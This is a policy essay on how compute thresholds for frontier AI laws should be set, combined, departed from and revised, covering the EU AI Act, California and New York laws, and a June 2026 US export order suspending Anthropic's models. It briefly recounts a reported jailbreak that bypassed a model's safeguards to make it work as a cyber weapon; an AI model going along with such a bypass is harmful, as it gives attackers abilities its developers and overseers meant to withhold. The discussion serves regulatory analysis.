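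Later evidence suggests that training compute has grown more slowly than forecast. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, which is only about five times a threshold of 10^26. Anthropic has also disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that not all the leading developers have moved above that threshold, contrary to what the forecasters assumed.

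Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and found a steadier 14 to 16 a year, with a range from 6 to 35. That is almost exactly the group size Erben and colleagues want. But a single company can distort the count. In mid-2025, Grok 3 was so much larger than any other model that the rule would have set the line at 4.6×10^25 and caught only six of the 25 models with estimates.

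None of these totals is the number of models a law covers. Some of the models were released only in China, some came out before the European duties began, and it isn't clear that a video generator counts as general-purpose. The forecasts also leave out companies that modify someone else's model, though the European rules can cover them.

### The case against raising the line

The strongest objection to a European line at 10^26 is that it would exempt models that may be dangerous. Less capable models can still do harm, and compute isn't a reliable guide to capability. DeepSeek-R1 already falls below the current line, and the higher one would also exempt many of the Claude models of 2026. It would still cover models that simply used a lot of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators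 didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

A line set too low is also easier to detect than one set too high. If it is too low, officials will examine a run of harmless models and have grounds to raise it, which is the test Erben and colleagues propose. If it is too high, nobody examines the models that needed scrutiny, so the error stays hidden until something goes wrong. That is a good reason to start low and move up, at least where each examination is affordable.

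Erben and colleagues reply that the line doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model below it. This safeguard is real, but it depends on somebody noticing the model. It also requires officials to impose the heavier duties on a company that had good reason to think itself exempt, which Schauer thought they find harder than excusing harmless models caught by a low line.

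A shortage of examiners doesn't require a higher threshold for every duty. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model but doesn't oblige it to evaluate every model that a developer notifies. An office that can evaluate 15 models could receive 70 notifications and choose which models to evaluate. Choosing also takes time, but much less than evaluating all 70.

The remaining argument for a higher line is that it would lift the burden on small developers. Epoch now puts the cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP in the tens of millions of dollars, several times the $7 million that Heim and Koessler assumed. If a run cost $30 million and European duties cost a hypothetical $700,000, the duties would add about 2 percent. That would be a nuisance for a university consortium and hardly noticeable for a large company. Europe would lose little by keeping 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for notification and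 reserving the most expensive examinations for models that look worrying after officials read the notification.

### Measuring something else

The discussion so far assumes that the threshold should be set on training compute. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier models. Their advice, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts the quantities a threshold could use into four categories.

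| What the law measures | Example from another field | When the developer knows it | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its staff | US workplace rules excuse firms with up to 10 employees from some injury records | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| The cost of making the model, including compute | US air pollution permits start at 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant | Around the start of training | A weak guide to what the model can do |
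| Test results for the model | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact, such as its users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Makers of open models can't count their users |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can exempt small companies. If they fear that criminals will misuse a particular ability, they should test for that ability, and if they fear widespread disruption, they should count users.

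Three practical requirements narrow the choice of what to measure. If a duty applies during training, its threshold must use a quantity that the developer knows by then, which rules out test results and user numbers. People must also agree on how to measure the quantity, and somebody other than the developer should be able to check it. A New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and very few concluded that it did. Compute thresholds share this weakness because developers estimate their own training compute.

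Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees relative to their importance, and DeepSeek was smaller still, while a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI would meet a size threshold. The paper also advises against using training compute alone, though it accepts compute as an easy first filter. It considers test results and user numbers more promising in principle but not yet ready to use.

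SB 53, signed three months later, still uses total revenue, but only for companies that have also trained a frontier model, so it does not cover the retailer.

### Covering the company instead of the model

The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A small office may find it easier to supervise twelve companies than to examine 33 models.

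Dean Ball, who criticized compute thresholds in 2024, made a similar proposal with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say that legislators could vary it or count only spending on compute.

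Their first argument is that many risks aren't tied to any one model. A company might fail to guard an algorithm that a hostile state could steal, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might do what none could do alone. A law that covers the company can address these risks, which a threshold on each model's training compute misses.

They also think a company is easier to define than a model. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, whether a failed training run counts, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. American states might answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Under their approach, a company would report regularly on whatever it is training, storing or selling, and nobody would have to decide where one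 model ends and another begins.

One argument against using test results as the trigger is that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This matters because the public still depends on the companies for most of what it knows about their models.

The approach would clearly reduce both kinds of error. It would cover Anthropic's 2026 models whatever their compute, because the company presumably spends far more than $1 billion a year, and it would exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that it could miss a great deal if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that. Even then, they expect the leading companies to need special rules, because the newest risks should appear there first.

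They are less worried about evasion. A company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The threshold still needs a definition of which research counts. Their sample text includes only research aimed at models with broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human thinking. Accountants would have to decide which salaries, failed experiments and chips count as such research, much as engineers now decide which operations count as training.

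According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would write binding rules for all frontier developers under government supervision. This approach would still require a test for which developers count as frontier.

### What "and" and "or" do

A law can combine several of these measures. If a model must meet two tests to be covered, the law catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. If meeting either test is enough, it does the opposite.

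Suppose 50 of 200 models need scrutiny. A compute threshold flags 35 of those 50 and 30 of the 150 harmless models. A capability test flags 40 of the 50 and 15 of the harmless ones. Assume the two make mistakes independently. The last two columns show the weighted total of all mistakes for a light duty and a very heavy one. For the light duty, a miss counts as 9 and needless scrutiny as 1. For the very heavy duty, a miss counts as 1 and needless scrutiny as 3.

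| Trigger | Misses | Needless examinations | Total cost, light duty | Total cost, heavy duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 15 | 30 | 165 | 105 |
| Test only | 10 | 15 | 105 | 55 |
| Compute and test | 22 | 3 | 201 | 31 |
| Compute or test | 3 | 42 | 69 | 129 |

Applying a duty to models flagged by either the compute threshold or the capability test is the best choice for the light duty and the worst for the heavy one, while requiring both flags is the reverse. This difference depends heavily on how independent the two tests are. If they flagged exactly the same models, both combinations would give the same result as compute alone.

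Most existing laws, including those of South Korea, California and New York, join their tests with "and". So did SB 1047, whose sponsors added the $100 million cost test to the 10^26 threshold because falling prices would otherwise bring in more and more ordinary models. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million bought about 1.4×10^26 operations, so the cost test would have been the harder one to meet. If compute then became cheaper by a factor of 1.35 a year, the effective threshold would reach 3.5×10^26 after three years without any amendment to the law. That rise suits a law about the largest training runs, but it would be a defect in a law about dangerous abilities, because better methods make those abilities cheaper to reach each year.

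Under the European Act, a model can qualify either through its compute or through a decision by the Commission. In making that decision, the Commission may consider the model's test results and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss mixed versions, such as one in which a developer that had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP might have duties covering everything it does. They regard this as a sensible intermediate step.

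If a capability test is joined to a compute threshold by "or", somebody has to run the test on every model, including the small ones. The table doesn't include this expense, which compute filters exist to avoid. Testing only the models above the compute line is cheaper, but it amounts to an "and", so it misses any model that either stage misses. In the example, 15 of the "and" rule's 22 misses happen at the compute stage, before anyone has run a test.

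A law could arrange the stages by how much work each duty takes. Notification takes little work, so the law can require it of any developer that passes either a fairly low compute line or a line on research spending. Examination takes officials a lot of work, so they can reserve it for notified models that also do well on tests of dangerous abilities. This arrangement would cover Anthropic's smaller models as well as a very large model from an unknown start-up. It would still miss an efficient model from a company that spends little, possibly the next DeepSeek, unless an official has the power to ask about it anyway.

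## When should officials be free to depart from the number?

Officials can correct a threshold's mistakes only if the law lets them depart from the number. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission depart from its threshold in either direction, under a written procedure. In June 2026, American officials followed almost no published procedure when they decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

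### Contesting the European presumption

A developer that wants to contest the presumption at 10^25 FLOP can send its arguments to the Commission with the compulsory notification, which must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

Most developers would presumably argue that their model is less capable than its compute suggests. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks them to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises them to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as its size, training methods and the tools it will use. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP should have a better chance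 than one at 10^26.

These developers benefit as AI advances, because the Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. GPT-4 led the field in early 2023, but a new model that only matched it today would be far behind.

A developer could instead accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This argument seems likely to succeed only rarely, because the Commission won't count safety measures as a reason. Even a model that refuses every dangerous request stays in the systemic-risk category, since its developer has to make sure the refusals keep working.

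Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and let it see the file. The Commission must give reasons whichever way it decides. However, the heavier duties apply until it decides, and the guidelines set no deadline. If the duties cost $700,000, spread evenly over a year, a developer that waits eight months for a favourable decision will have spent about $467,000, possibly on a model that newer ones have replaced.

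A decision in the developer's favour may also be temporary. If the facts behind it change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria but leaves the Commission to weigh them.

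The duties then begin on the day the Commission informs the developer, which is fair to a company that had good reason to think it was exempt. If a developer crossed the threshold and kept quiet, the duties run from the moment of crossing, and the developer may have to pay a fine.

A designated developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and its request must rest on reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would instead have to ask the EU's courts to annul the designation.

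When the Commission is slow to decide, the threshold continues to determine a developer's duties. A harmless model above the threshold keeps its heavy duties while officials consider a rebuttal, and a dangerous model below it avoids them while officials consider a designation. A mistake in either direction does limited damage, though, because these decisions affect only which duties a developer has and don't take a model off the market.

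### The order to Anthropic

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a secret threshold. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing under this arrangement and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

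Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. It normally publishes lists of the goods, software and technology that need an export licence. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

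Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter of this kind on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could access Fable 5, which the company had just released to the public, or Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

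The government's reasons came out afterwards, in pieces. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account is summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

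Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) treats the jailbreak as minor, describing it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had exposed a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that every developer's safeguards have similar gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

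The dispute therefore depended on whether the jailbreak unlocked abilities that people couldn't already get elsewhere. Independent testers could probably have made good progress on that question within days. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders took Anthropic's side in an open letter, according to *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The government published no evidence that would let anyone check its account.

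On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers can't tell what they would have to do to avoid a similar order.

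### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Agencies were still building the testing framework that Trump had ordered. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the request the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

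OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 partners. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The White House cleared a general release about two weeks later, after technical testing, according to DW.

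OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic had made such requests voluntary in name only. Kessler's testimony supports this. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

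Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration kept it secret. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) points out that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The case for discretion

A fixed number would have handled Fable 5 badly. The model was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from hacking tasks. The two presumably had much the same underlying abilities, so a compute threshold or a test of those abilities would probably have treated them alike. They differed in their safeguards, and the government became concerned when someone found a way around those safeguards after the release. An official could consider that discovery straight away, but legislators couldn't have written it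 into a threshold beforehand.

Discretion also suits a field that changes rapidly and has too few cases for a rule to save much money. Officials can undo their mistakes quickly. Lutnick reversed his order within three weeks, whereas Congress took 24 years to raise the crack cocaine thresholds.

Discretion also lets officials prevent unreasonable results. A university that trains a mediocre model with just over 10^25 FLOP shouldn't need a new law to be exempted from duties meant for companies like OpenAI.

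Some of the administration's critics accept that it needs a power of this sort. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with safeguards. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, clear process based in law.

### What went wrong without criteria

Officials who decide case by case may treat similar companies differently. On 22 June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with hacking abilities that rival those of Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that the update met far less political resistance. This may have been justified, since OpenAI announced the update as part of its work with security companies, while anyone could use Fable 5. The restriction on GPT-5.6 a few days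 later also suggests that officials weren't simply favouring OpenAI. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a difference in treatment is sensible or the result of favouritism.

In February and March, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government was expected to contest the ruling. This separate case doesn't show that the Commerce Department had the same motive, but it makes Anthropic's suspicion reasonable, especially since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

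Discretion also gives an advantage to companies with private access to officials. A competitor could report a jailbreak as Amazon did, but with the aim of damaging the accused company, which might hear of it only when the letter arrived. Amazon probably wasn't trying to damage Anthropic, because it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power.

Developers and their customers also find it hard to plan. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and its customers had no warning. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, also had doubts and asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation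 "equates to more national security".

### How good do the officials have to be?

Discretion improves on a threshold only if officials can tell when the threshold is wrong. Suppose a threshold sorts 40 models and puts 12 on the wrong side. If officials review all 40, correcting 75 percent of the mistakes and overturning 10 percent of the right answers, they fix nine errors and introduce about three, which leaves about six. Less expert officials might correct half the mistakes and overturn a quarter of the right answers. They would fix six errors and introduce seven, raising the total from 12 to 13.

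Let f be the chance that officials overturn a wrong answer, s the chance that they overturn a right one, W the number of wrong answers and R the number of right ones. Their review reduces the total number of errors if

f / s > R / W

Here the threshold gets 28 cases right and 12 wrong, so officials reduce the number of errors only if they are more than about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the threshold made only four mistakes, they would have to be more than nine times as likely. Compute is a poor enough proxy that competent officials should be able to improve on it, but with a more accurate threshold they could easily add more errors than they remove.

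It isn't clear that the American officials were good enough in June. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government hadn't hired the experts it needed and called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with their developers, was responsible for the technical assessment. The Atlantic Council article describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Kessler also acknowledged that his bureau had not had other departments review the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

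### Why nobody got a ruling

The Commerce Department's legal position was uncertain. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered foreigners everywhere. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

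It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The export-control bureau had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software generally wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely replies, including the argument that foreign companies could use a model's answers to train their own, and still calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

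A court could have settled this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. OpenAI would have had even less to challenge, because it had received a request, not an order.

The Pentagon case shows that judges can examine such decisions. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin compared the government's actions with the documents that were supposed to justify them and called that record "slim". But her ruling came six months after the first of those actions. A restriction that lasts two or three weeks will usually end before a court can issue such a ruling, though it may already have damaged the company.

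### Rules for departing from a rule

The American and European systems fail in different ways, and several proposals that followed the June orders would help with both. Under these proposals, a published number would apply by default, and officials could depart from it in either direction if they met certain conditions.

The number can be public even if the tests behind it are secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption, where companies could read the limits on key length while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A public threshold for hacking ability would be harder to write than a limit on key length, but even with a rough one, developers would know when to expect a review.

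Whoever wants to depart from the number should have to prove that it gives the wrong answer. The developer should carry that burden when its model is above the threshold, as in the EU. The government should carry it when officials want to regulate a model below the threshold or withdraw a product. A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, would let a restriction continue only with a written decision and a finding checked by an independent body. The Atlantic Council article suggests that CAISI evaluate models and that the export-control bureau be allowed to restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. The threshold for a review therefore shouldn't depend on what they volunteer.

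Some emergencies leave no time for a hearing, so officials need to be able to act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. The Atlantic Council article proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they can suspend public access to a model. They would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence.

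The Anthropic order lasted 19 days, so the 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened it. The written finding would have mattered more. Officials could have described the harm and kept the order if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, but they would have struggled to write the finding if Anthropic was right.

Officials should also publish their reasons, leaving out technical details that would help attackers. Later developers could then cite earlier decisions in their own cases, and courts could check the reasoning. A judge can read the classified part in private. Courts would still have to work quickly, and the law should let them rule on an order that has already ended. Otherwise, officials could avoid review by withdrawing each restriction just before the hearing.

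Written reasons don't guarantee consistency, since American judges' sentences diverged after *Booker* even though the judges still had to give such reasons. The authority would also have to compare its own past decisions.

### Two models near the line

Suppose a group of Nordic universities trains a model with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, mainly to serve speakers of small languages. It scores 122 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Mistral Large did in 2024 and far below the 166 of GPT-6 Astra. A start-up trains another model with 8×10^24 FLOP, largely by having it learn from a bigger one. The start-up's model scores 158, and outside researchers find that it can break into most of the simulated company networks they give it.

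| System | Universities' model | Start-up's model |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid line at 10^25 FLOP | Heavier duties for as long as the law stands | No heavier duties |
| EU procedure | Heavier duties until the Commission accepts a rebuttal | No heavier duties until the Commission designates it |
| American practice in June 2026 | Probably no restrictions | Possible withdrawal within hours, if officials hear about it |
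| Default number with controlled departures | Expensive duties pause if officials miss a 30-day deadline | Temporary duties at once, then a full decision within 30 days |

Under the last system, the universities notify the Commission and send their test results. If it hasn't answered after 30 days, they can stop the most expensive work, such as extended testing, but must still report serious incidents. At $700,000 a year, they will have spent about $58,000 by then. The deadline shouldn't remove every duty, because developers could then escape them all by sending a busy office more weak arguments than it can answer in time. If the Commission accepts the universities' case, it publishes its reasons, and a similar group can rely on them the following year.

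The start-up will complain that it stayed below the threshold, but the law allows officials to include a model below it if they have evidence. The Commission sends the start-up the researchers' results along with a temporary designation, and the start-up has two weeks to reply. It might show that the simulated networks were unrealistically easy. If it can't, the Commission makes the designation final and publishes a summary. A court can then decide whether the evidence supports the finding, without having to decide how dangerous AI is in general.

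Speed matters most if the start-up plans to let anyone download the model. Once people have copies, officials can't recall them by designating the model or issuing an export order, so they would need to know about the model before its release. The start-up has no duty to notify them at 8×10^24 FLOP, and under a voluntary scheme it could choose not to. A duty to notify from about 5×10^24 FLOP would close that gap with little burden on developers.

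## How should a threshold be revised as the technology moves?

European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. In the three years since, the largest training runs have grown, and developers have learned to get the same abilities from much less compute. A fixed threshold therefore captures more and more ordinary models and misses others that are as capable as the ones it first caught.

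### Three years of drift

Suppose legislators want the line to keep its place relative to the biggest models, and those models take g times as much compute each year. After t years the line should be at

T = 10^25 × g^t

If they want it to keep catching the same abilities, and the compute needed for those abilities falls by a factor of d each year, the line should be at

T = 10^25 / d^t

Erben and colleagues take g to be between four and five, based on the growth of notable models between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth since 2020 matches the top of that range. The older estimate of d is 2.7 a year, and Epoch's best guess in 2026 is 10. The table applies these rates to the three years since December 2023.

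| What the line follows | Yearly rate | Line in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest models, at the fast estimate | Rises 5 times | 1.25×10^27 |
| The biggest models, at the slow estimate | Rises 4 times | 6.4×10^26 |
| The largest run that outsiders know of | Rises 2.3 times | 1.3×10^26 |
| The abilities of a 10^25 model in 2023, older estimate | Falls 2.7 times | 5×10^23 |
| The abilities of a 10^25 model in 2023, Epoch's best guess | Falls 10 times | 10^22 |

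The middle row compares GPT-4, at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, with Grok 4, still the largest known run at about 5×10^26. That is a 24-fold increase in the three and three-quarter years since GPT-4 came out, or about 2.3 times a year. Some company may have trained a bigger model without disclosing it, which would make the true rate higher.

Even the two mildest corrections, 1.3×10^26 and 5×10^23, differ by a factor of about 250. Raising the threshold exempts more small, capable models, and lowering it covers a larger number of ordinary ones. No single change fixes both errors, so legislators have to decide which one they mind more.

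Lowering a compute threshold to keep covering the same abilities soon becomes impractical. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, one of 10^22 costs tens of thousands, which a university laboratory could pay out of a grant. Lowering the threshold may also be unnecessary. Erben and colleagues point out that a model that was risky when it first appeared may stop being so once others have built defences, sometimes with the help of AI. Anyone can now download a model better than GPT-4, so officials would learn little by examining another one.

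Erben and colleagues want the threshold to rise as the biggest models grow, and would lower it only as a last resort. Other rules would have to deal with abilities that spread to smaller models. I think that is the right choice for the threshold, but it leaves the harder half of the problem, the smaller models, to whoever has the power to act on them.

Erben and colleagues' framework also assumes that compute grows faster than efficiency, though they say the measurements are very uncertain. Epoch's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year and compute only fivefold. Erben and colleagues name two developments that could undermine a rising threshold. One is efficiency growing faster than compute, because small models would then gain new abilities sooner. The other is developers improving existing models with further training that uses little compute, instead of building bigger ones.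 They saw no sign of this second development in 2025, but GPT-5 came close to it that August.

Better measurements would help, but they are expensive because researchers have to train models with and without a new method, ideally at full scale, to find out how much compute it saves. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities should pay for such experiments. Epoch's 80 percent interval for d runs from 2 to 50, which would put the threshold after three years anywhere from about 10^24 down to 8×10^19. Given that range, some public funding for these experiments seems worthwhile.

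### Tying the line to the largest run

A law could set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5×10^25 FLOP. It would rise whenever a larger run became known, without legislators having to amend the law.

The drawback of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run is that developers can't be sure where it will be. Suppose the largest known run is 3×10^26, so the threshold is 3×10^25, and a start-up begins a run of 4×10^25 in February. It notifies the authorities and hires people to do the testing. In April a competitor announces a run of 6×10^26. The threshold doubles to 6×10^25, and the start-up has paid for staff it didn't need. If the competitor exaggerated and its run was really below 4×10^26, the start-up is covered again.

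Companies could also move the threshold on purpose. A leading developer that publicises a run of 10^27 raises the threshold to 10^26, which still covers its new model but no longer covers its cheaper models at 8×10^25. If it kept the run secret, the threshold would stay lower and its smaller rivals would still face the duties. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure, and outsiders have few ways to check the figures. In November 2026 several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding European duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

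A formula based on the trend across many models would be harder for one company to manipulate, and developers could calculate the threshold years ahead. But the trend can be wrong. If the negotiators of 2023 had written fivefold yearly growth into the Act, the threshold would now be 1.25×10^27, two and a half times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Fourfold growth would also have put it above Grok 4, so at either rate the threshold would cover no publicly known model.

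Neither formula accounts for efficiency. Each time the threshold rises, a model that reaches the frontier with a tenth of the usual compute falls further below it.

### Reviews at fixed dates

Erben and colleagues recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models are, and how fast efficiency is improving.

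Because a threshold has to last until the next review, reviewers must allow for expected growth when they set it. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount used in the largest training runs doubles in six months. If it actually grows 2.3-fold a year, that amount increases only about 1.5 times, and reviewers who planned for a doubling will have set the threshold about a third too high.

This method helps developers plan. Large training runs usually take two to six months, so a company that knows the review dates can often tell which threshold will apply when its run finishes. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also publish a non-binding range for future thresholds and avoid changing the threshold while projects are under way, except in an emergency.

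Companies that know when a threshold will change can time their releases around it. A developer that expects the threshold to rise on 1 July has a reason to delay a June release, which does little harm because the model would have stopped being covered a few weeks later anyway. An expected reduction in the threshold is worse, because a developer might rush a model out before it takes effect, especially if models already on the market are exempt. Some such exemption is hard to avoid, since a lower threshold would otherwise cover years of old models that nobody is worried about.

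A threshold can become outdated between reviews. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three in six months. Scheduling regular reviews also doesn't guarantee regular updates, as the US Sentencing Commission's neglect of its fraud table shows.

### A standing body of experts

After comparing the methods, Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a dedicated regulatory body. Permanent staff can track how the relation between compute and capability changes, whereas a committee that meets twice a year may miss a trend that develops between meetings. Permanent staff also build expertise and give foreign regulators a regular point of contact.

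Developers would find the threshold much harder to predict, since it could change in any month. They could also try to influence the experts. For example, a large company with an unreleased small model that has striking abilities could show it to officials just as a smaller competitor is finishing a training run, hoping they lower the threshold in time to cover the competitor's model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the faster response is probably worth it.

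The two recommendations are more compatible than they first appear, because the summary also calls for experts to work between reviews, with the option of calling an extra one. I would let the experts monitor the technology continuously but allow the threshold to change only on published dates. If a breakthrough between those dates makes one small model dangerous, officials with a power like the EU's can designate that model, which is quicker than changing the threshold and affects only one developer. An emergency change to the threshold makes sense only if a new method is about to produce many such models at once.

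### Numbers that expire

A legislature can also give the threshold an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody renews it. This is meant to prevent the kind of inertia that kept the old American thresholds for crack cocaine and bank size in force for years.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what remains in the law once the threshold expires. In Europe the presumption would disappear, but the legal test behind it, whether a model matches the most advanced ones, would remain, and officials would have to show that each model meets it. In California the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the statute would hardly work without it.

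Developers would know the expiry date long in advance but not what would follow it. Those who wanted the duties to end would have a strong reason to obstruct a renewal. Other laws have expired this way, including the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and didn't renew in 2004.

A law could avoid this by replacing an expired threshold with a stricter one. For example, a threshold of 10^26 would drop to 10^25 if nobody renewed it by the set date. Developers would then press for a timely review, and so would officials who didn't want the extra notifications. The stricter threshold has to be tolerable, because a distracted legislature will eventually miss the deadline.

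### Why laws leave updating out

Legislators often give nobody the power to update a threshold. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) try to answer their reasons in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written for the academics who were advising Governor Newsom and published by the Institute for Law & AI. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because without it a law will by default stop covering what its drafters had in mind.

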